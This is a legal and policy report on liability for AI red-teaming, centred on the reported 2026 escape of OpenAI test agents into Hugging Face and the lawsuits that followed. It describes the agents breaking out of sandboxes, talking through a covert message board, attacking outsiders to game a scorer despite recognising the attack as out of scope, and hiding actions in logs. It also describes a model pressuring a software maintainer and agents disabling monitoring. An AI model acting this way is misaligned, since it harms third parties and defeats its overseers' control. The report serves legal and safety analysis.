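# Legal exposure for AI safety red-teaming and its effect on willingness to test

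## What is being tested, and which laws can reach it

AI developers, governments and independent researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, both before and after release. In some tests, they give an AI agent a task that would be a crime if a person carried it out against a real target, such as breaking into a computer or tricking someone into revealing a password. An AI agent is a system that can run code, browse websites or operate other software by itself. Legal exposure is the chance that running such a test leads to a prosecution, a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty. Most of the law involved was not written specifically for this kind of testing, since the main laws on hacking, copyright and negligence are older than AI agents.

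An *agent evaluation* gives tasks to an AI system that can take actions, to see what it can or will do. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Many tests are both. The term "red-teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation's systems, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). AI researchers use the term more loosely, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who may or may not have the company's explicit consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a narrower working definition of structured testing for flaws, typically in controlled conditions and with the developer's collaboration. The difference matters in law because a security test is distinguished from a hacking offence mainly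 by permission.

### A hacking exercise with the safeguards off

The standard example is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester simulates a made-up company's small computer network, hides secret information (the "flag") on one of the machines, and tells the agent to break in and fetch it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tester does not prescribe a method. The agent might guess weak passwords, look for a page that exposes login details, or use a method nobody had thought of, which the exercise is partly meant to reveal.

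A publicly released model would probably refuse such a task or fail to finish it. Its safety training inclines it to refuse harmful requests, separate programs called classifiers block dangerous inputs and outputs, and the company monitors use. Testers remove some of these protections. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the exercises it describes without the usual classifiers and monitoring, though the models kept their safety training. For some other tests, it uses "helpful-only" versions that lack that training too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further by deliberately making the open internet available. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes these tests, which also ran with the classifiers off, so that the agent had what a capable human attacker would have.

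A successful test of an AI agent proves more than a failed one. Capturing the flag shows that the agent can do it, but failing to capture it shows little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure with the safeguards on is especially hard to interpret, since the agent may have lacked the skill or a classifier may have stopped it. That ambiguity is dangerous because a classifier protects only while it works. A user may find a way around it, or a thief may copy the model and run it without the classifier, and any skill it was blocking will still be there.

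So testers try to bring the lower bound as close as they can to the real maximum. OpenAI says it runs hacking evaluations without production classifiers because it needs to know the maximum ability in order to design the safeguards. It gives this reason in its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators can estimate how much protection the filters provide by comparing results with and without them. They worry most about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, because developers use these results to decide whether to release a model.

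The safeguards removed for testing might otherwise stop the agent if containment, the technical barriers around the test, fails. Anthropic writes that its ordinary release safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, in which models under test got into the systems of three real organisations. Realistic tests add to the risk because they are built to resemble real company networks, so the agent can mistake a real network for part of the exercise.

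There is decent evidence that the testing is useful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that the work is particularly hard where several agents interact.

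### Who tests, and what each tester controls

A **developer** that tests its own model holds that model, chooses which safeguards to remove, usually runs the machines, and decides what to publish. It can also authorize attacks on its own systems, but not on anyone else's, so OpenAI cannot consent to a break-in on Hugging Face's behalf.

A **contracted evaluator** tests a developer's model by agreement, and the two split control of the testing. Charnock and colleagues divide what the developer grants into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access ranges from "black-box", where the evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs, to "white-box", where the evaluator can inspect the model's internals and retrain it. Most evaluators get black-box access, and their time can be short. Apollo Research, a non-government evaluator, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's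 Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues report that the contracts are typically custom-written and confidential, and that developers can substantially influence the testing's timing, scope and publication.

The evaluator may instead control the test environment, and then the split becomes a legal problem. The incidents that Anthropic reported involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that also tests OpenAI's models. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the model did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between it and Irregular. Dividing the blame would depend partly on whose job it was to check the connection.

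An **outside researcher** works without being employed or hired by the company, normally through an ordinary account on the released product, with the safeguards on. Permission comes from the company's terms of service, and those terms often withhold it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that none of seven leading developers gave comprehensive protection to such research, and that company terms barred researchers from, for example, defeating a chatbot's safeguards to assess national security threats. The sanction is a ban or, possibly, a lawsuit. What the outside researcher does control is the write-up, which no company has to approve. (Researchers can also download a model whose developer has published it and run it on their own machines. They then need no account, but containment becomes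 their own responsibility.)

A **government institute** such as AISI resembles a contracted evaluator with better access. AISI describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off developers' filters, and argues that state-run testers also bring national security expertise that private ones lack. It builds its own environments and decides what its agents may attack. In a post on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents in the test behind AISI's 2026 incident were authorised to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet. The tester's legal permission to run a test is therefore separate from the permission it gives its agents.

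### Three routes to legal exposure

One route to liability is *harm to an outsider*, where the agent goes outside the exercise and takes data from, or otherwise harms, someone who never agreed to take part. A contract between the developer and the evaluator may settle which of them pays, but it cannot waive the victim's claim.

Another is *missing permission*. A researcher who probes a company's system without permission can break its terms of service or, on some readings, a hacking or copyright statute, even if they work carefully, hurt nobody, and report the flaw privately.

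The remaining route is *results used against the tester*. Suppose a developer records in March that its model can be prompted to help with fraud, and a fraud victim sues in June. In American civil litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on responsibility for AI systems, argues that risk logs and safety filters are open to discovery, and compares them to the internal safety documents that courts have long admitted in product liability cases. Brundage and colleagues imagine a variant for evaluators, in which a company sues an auditor over honest findings that hurt the company's products or share price.

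Developers may not avoid this last problem by declining to test. *Operational Agency* also argues that red-teaming remains the industry's standard of care, even though the US government has rescinded the executive order that endorsed it. If a court agreed, a lack of test results could also count against a developer.

A single event can involve all three routes. Anthropic discovered its incidents by rereading its transcripts, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for the same records that allowed Anthropic to warn them.

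What each tester controls suggests a rough ranking:

| Tester | Harm to an outsider | Missing permission | Results used against the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High when agents run without safeguards | Low for its own model and machines | High: it keeps the logs and sells the product |
| Contracted evaluator | High if it builds or runs the environment | Low within the contract's limits | Moderate: the developer may contest findings, and victims may seek records |
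| Outside researcher | Usually low on a released product; higher on a downloaded model | High: company terms often forbid the test | Moderate: publishing findings can reveal a breach of terms |
| Government institute | High if agents can reach the internet, subject to special rules on suing the state | Low for models supplied by agreement | Lower: it sells no product, though its records may matter in other people's cases |

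### Crimes, civil claims and the kinds of protection

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek fines or prison. In a civil claim, the injured party sues, usually needs to show only that its account is more likely than not, and seeks money or an order to stop. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking law, allows both. Regulators could also act. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that some experts want the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to treat break-ins by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice. In all of these, the defendant is a person or an organisation, since an AI agent cannot be prosecuted.

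Most serious crimes have a *mental element*, something the defendant must have known, intended or recklessly ignored. Justice Department guidance, as Johnson describes it, requires prosecutors in CFAA cases to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In the hacking exercise, an engineer who believed the network was sealed did not know that the agent was inside a real company's server. The engineer's position is much worse if they read the log, see the real company's name and let the run continue.

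Civil claims often need less. *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if the defendant did not intend or foresee the particular result. The argument would be about precautions, such as whether anyone checked every path to the internet before starting and watched the logs as the agent worked. Anthropic names both as measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. *Strict liability* is liability for harm regardless of the care taken. American courts impose it for a short list of activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives, and in some claims over defective products.

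Four kinds of protection are easily confused, and they differ a good deal in strength:

- An *exemption* takes conduct outside a prohibition, so that there is no violation to begin with.
- A *defence* leaves the conduct inside the prohibition but excuses a defendant who establishes certain facts. It helps only after someone has brought a case, by which time the tester is already paying lawyers.
- A *safe harbour* is a promise or rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to punishment or a lawsuit. A legislature can create one that binds everybody. A company can bind only itself, which is what Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to do in 2024.
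- A *prosecutor's policy of not charging* leaves the law as it was. The Justice Department adopted one in 2022 for good-faith security research, meaning testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not stop a private company from suing or a state prosecutor from charging, and the department can withdraw it.

The 2022 policy is also limited to security. Longpre and colleagues extend its definition to any behaviour that a company's usage rules forbid, such as toxic or deceptive output, but their broader definition does not bind the department. The policy fits escaped agents poorly, because a tester whose agent enters a stranger's server was not trying to find and fix flaws in that server.

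### Safer tests or fewer tests

A tester who faces legal risk can take more care or do less testing. AISI did both after its incident, although the reason it gave was security, not fear of a lawsuit. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the evaluations, then resumed most of the work by the start of October. Private evaluators may find it harder to resume testing after a pause. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors may rationally turn down the riskiest systems, where independent review is most valuable, because their fees and capital are small compared with the harm a frontier model could do.

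The legal rule affects which response a tester picks. Suppose a test costs 10 to run with good containment and still leaves an expected 3 of harm to outsiders. The tester gains 12 from it, and the public gains another 20 because the released model is safer. The test is worth running because its total benefit of 32 exceeds its total cost of 13. A careful tester would run it under a negligence rule, paying 10 to gain 12, but not under strict liability, where paying for the expected harm raises the tester's cost to 13. If the public gained nothing, strict liability would give the better result, because the total cost of 13 would exceed the benefit of 12.

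This assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care and that testers know in advance what it is. For agent evaluations, neither is settled, and a tester unsure of the standard may give up the test even under a negligence rule. Whether legal risk makes tests safer or rarer depends largely on whether a precaution within the tester's means lowers the liability, and on how much of the test's benefit goes to people other than the one who would be sued.

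## The escapes during testing in 2026 and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The lawsuits are mostly about what OpenAI knew beforehand, how good its precautions were, and whether it had described them honestly.

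Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could strike non-public information from METR's report, and METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's report, and it did not examine the earlier incidents during training or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. OpenAI, the defendant, is therefore the only first-hand source on the earliest warnings.

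### Two months of warnings

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment, or sandbox, and could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package service and failed, but it left a file behind. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in the same place. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.

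The first of these episodes happened during training rather than a safety test, so a law that protected only safety tests might not have applied.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found evidence of the takeover, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They spent that day and the next closing the routes they knew about, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

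OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or did not grasp its significance. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision to restart after two days may be the hardest part of the record for OpenAI to defend, because its staff had by then seen agents take over part of the test's infrastructure.

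### The break-in

Agents built a new message board on 8 July and reached the internet the same day. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. Part of that training had taken place while the earlier message board was running. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public, accounted for less of the activity and ran with its usual safeguards reduced.

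METR counted about 1,200 agents that joined the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves, but they expected the automated scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, in which case the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

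About 700 agents took part. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server unit to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other online services as staging points.

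No one at OpenAI detected the attack while it was happening. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in the log, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anyone who uses those transcripts as evidence will have to allow for that.

### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It announced the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

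On 19 July, an alert showed that agents under evaluation were gaining control of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, a separate attack from the one the company had been investigating. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. This showed that the two companies had been investigating the same event.

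OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, though it found and closed one more version on 29 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and lower-risk hacking evaluations did not restart automatically. By early August, OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI made these cuts in testing well before the lawsuits over the incident, so they are poor evidence that the lawsuits discouraged testing.

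### Different failures at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. In the three incidents that Anthropic found in its old transcripts, there was no barrier because of the misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Anthropic's position on intent is better than OpenAI's, since it had not received a series of alerts that agents were getting out. Its position on care may be no better, because checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes little effort.

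AISI deliberately left the connection open in its July test, during which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model attacked just as often. A written instruction was weak containment for that model, and a tester who relied on one alone would struggle to show reasonable care.

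METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent researchers. OpenAI later argued, as part of its defence, that the problem was widespread. That argument has a drawback in court, because harm is easier to call foreseeable when a whole industry knows about the risk.

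### Plaintiffs whose computers were untouched

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI but had not sued by late September. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), said his group sued because Hugging Face had not. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes him telling WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction.

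State officials had acted earlier. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then issued a subpoena for information (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

A nonprofit and two states brought the main court actions, and none of the three claims that its own computers were broken into by OpenAI's agents. A private settlement between OpenAI and Hugging Face would not end any of these actions. Press coverage from the days around each filing reports no ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations.

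### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI broke the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), California's hacking statute, by knowingly entering Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing that entry. Bot Mutiny also lists CDAFA allegations that OpenAI took or used data from those systems and introduced a "computer contaminant" into them.

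LASST brings its case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it violates another law or because it is unfair in itself. LASST argues that OpenAI's conduct is unfair because it makes outsiders bear the consequences of the company's unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST supports this argument by citing a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

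To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. OpenAI could answer that LASST chose to spend those hours, and that explaining AI incidents is close to what such a group normally does.

The other difficulty is whether anyone acted knowingly. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. OpenAI says that the agents' actions were unintended and that it did not link them to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July. To support its claim about the agents, LASST quotes METR's finding that some of them reasoned that the conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Whether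 an agent's recorded reasoning can be treated as a company's state of mind is a question for hacking law.

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LASST would still have to prove what OpenAI knew. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the harm LASST claims is its own staff time, which is quite different from the damage to Hugging Face.

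Much of LASST's factual account comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's report, including the administrator takeover on 26 June, the shutdown on 5 July, the restart on 7 July and the figure of about 700 agents. OpenAI had published its report voluntarily, five weeks before the suit, and had let METR in to investigate. In a footnote to its own report, METR says its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the footnote shows that fear of consequences influenced how a safety finding reached the public. METR's concern was future access, and it does not mention lawsuits.

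LASST seeks a court order and its legal fees, but no damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through agents it develops or uses. Existing law already forbids such access, but under the order, a later escape could put OpenAI in contempt of court without a new lawsuit. Because the order would cover only knowing access, the parties could still have the same argument about what OpenAI's staff knew. Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

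OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called Hugging Face a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

Whitmer is also among the lawyers in a wider case from 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. Anthropic was sued even though it had searched its own records and published what it found.

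### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it endangers the public at large, and that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading its users and the public about how safely it tested its models.

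The second claim depends on whether OpenAI's conduct matched its statements. California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. This claim would be harder to bring against a company that had promised less. It does not require California to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone, or even that its containment was careless.

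On several points, OpenAI's account and the plaintiffs' allegations are quite close, and the dispute is over what to make of the facts:

| Point | What OpenAI has said | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | It switched some off so that results would reflect the models' true abilities | California: it deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous |
| The environment | It isolated the agents, with controls that balanced security and usefulness | California: the environment was "flawed and exploitable" and lacked proper oversight |
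| Early signs | Some could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response | California: OpenAI "ignored or missed" them, and the attack was foreseeable |
| Knowledge | The agents' actions were unintended | LASST: staff had actual knowledge or were wilfully blind |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its monitoring caught agents attacking its own systems, and that it then contacted Hugging Face. This version is only a little better for OpenAI, because the Hugging Face attack had been over for six days. The report's statement that responders had found an administrator-level takeover on 5 July, before the break-in began, is more useful to California.

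California also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the figure came from OpenAI, but the state suing the company made it public. The introduction to the complaint paraphrases the admission and does not define a loss of control, which could cover anything from an agent posting a forbidden note to a break-in at another company. In the reply quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri neither confirms nor disputes the admission. Axios had reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, a broader category of possible agent misbehaviour. Until OpenAI confirms the figure of 80 or the underlying document becomes public, it remains an allegation about a confidential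 disclosure.

California's claims extend well beyond the events of one week in July. The other targets it names include RubyGems (a repository of software code), the Wikimedia Foundation, a German website called DseWiki, and Australian government sites, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. California says that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

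California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only "a smattering" of publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Pusateri says OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort", publishing detailed technical and independent reports, and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

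The state is also using OpenAI's own publications in its suit. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. A developer may therefore supply evidence against itself by publishing, then face an obstruction claim if it withholds the rest of what it knows. The suit gives developers a reason to be cautious about what they publish, but little reason to think that publishing nothing would protect them.

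The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the practices it calls unlawful, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but it could be far larger if the court counted the people who received misleading statements instead. The injunction may matter more for testing, because a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI runs its experiments.

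Pusateri's main reply was that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Other companies' practices are relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but they may be a low standard. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. Comparing OpenAI with other labs also does little to answer the claim that its own statements were misleading.

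### Florida's motion to stop development

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the break-in. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continues. Much of the request still concerns ChatGPT. The injunction would bar minors in Florida from using the chatbot, restrict the collection of children's data, and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. The new demand is a ban on developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails.

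Florida uses the escapes as evidence for that ban. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Florida argues that these incidents show OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). It also argues that OpenAI has in effect agreed to the order, because its leaders have publicly asked for limits. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote. This second argument is legally weak, since a company can support rules for the whole industry without consenting to an order that binds it alone.

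Boone counts at least eight state lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users. OpenAI has reportedly responded that it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving the model. That response does not address the proposed limit on development.

Of the three plaintiffs, Florida is asking for the broadest order, and the effect of that order on testing is the hardest to predict. A halt to new models would leave OpenAI with fewer models to test. If the judge read "independent guardrails" to include outside testing, OpenAI would have to contract outside evaluators before it could continue, and they would run the same kind of hacking exercise that led to the lawsuits.

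## Hacking law when an agent under test breaks into another system

The main court actions over the 2026 escapes are all civil. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported in late September that the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the break-ins. A person who broke into Hugging Face in the same way would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law is harder to apply when an agent breaks in, because it punishes people who intend to enter a computer, and nobody at the testing companies appears to have chosen to break in.

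### One break-in under the CFAA

Suppose an engineer at an AI company starts an agent on a capture-the-flag exercise one evening. Its target is the simulated network of a fictional haulage firm, Marlow Freight. The engineer believes the network is sealed, but it is connected to the internet, and a real firm called Marlow Freight has a server there. The agent finds that server, guesses a weak password, copies a file of customer records and creates an account so it can return. The engineer reads the log the next morning and shuts everything down. The real Marlow Freight spends $30,000 on investigators.

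Four CFAA offences could apply:

| Provision | What the defendant did | Required state of mind | Required harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtained information | Intended the access | None for the basic offence |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sent a program, code or command that caused damage | Knew of the transmission and intended the damage | Damage |
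| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage | Damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage | Intended the access | Damage and loss |

Several of these elements are easy to prove. The CFAA covers any "protected computer", which SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains includes one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. That includes practically every server on the internet. The copied file counts as information obtained.

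The lack of authorisation is just as clear, since Marlow never gave permission and the password showed that its server was closed to the public. The answer would be different if the agent had only read Marlow's public website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". An agent that escapes a test and browses the open web has therefore not necessarily hacked anyone.

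The law defines damage and loss separately. *Damage* is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Courts have disagreed about whether copying alone qualifies, but the agent also altered Marlow's system by adding an account, which gives a prosecutor a better argument. *Loss* covers reasonable costs such as responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Marlow's $30,000 counts as loss even if the agent broke nothing.

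Section 1030(g) lets a victim sue over any of these offences. The victim must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and generally has two years to file. The lower civil standard of proof would help Marlow with disputed facts, but Marlow would still have to prove a violation, including the required intent. The section does not allow claims for negligent design or manufacture of software, so Marlow could not win by showing only that the company had built its agent carelessly.

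What remains is to identify the person who accessed the server, and then to show that this person intended to do so.

### Which person did the accessing

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to the law firm WSGR. The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if the agent had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

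The appeals court looked closely at how the Assistant worked. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

The court lifted the injunction. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court held that the user was the person accessing Amazon with this tool, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by sending the Assistant instructions. FindLaw (2026) reported that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*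 (2026).

An escaped test agent is not acting for a shopper. The party that accessed the other system could be the engineer who started the run, the engineer's employer, or any evaluator that supplied the environment. The court did not choose among parties like these. It expressly declined to decide whether a company could control an agent in such a way that the company itself would be accessing the system, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*. It also limited its decision to the evidence before it and did not address whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the branch of civil law that includes negligence.

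On this element, the AI company in the Marlow case is in a weaker position than Perplexity because it wrote the task and ran the agent on its own machines, which sent commands straight to Marlow's server. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may reach a different result if an agent contacts a third party's servers without going through a user's device. WSGR advises companies to avoid such direct connections, but a developer that runs its own tests can hardly do so.

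The law is less clear when a contracted evaluator runs the test. Suppose the evaluator queries a developer's model over the internet and runs the model's commands on the evaluator's own machines. The evaluator then resembles the Comet user, and the developer resembles Perplexity, because the developer's servers supply instructions but never contact the victim's system. On that reading, the evaluator accessed the victim's system, even though the developer may have removed the model's safeguards and usually has far more money.

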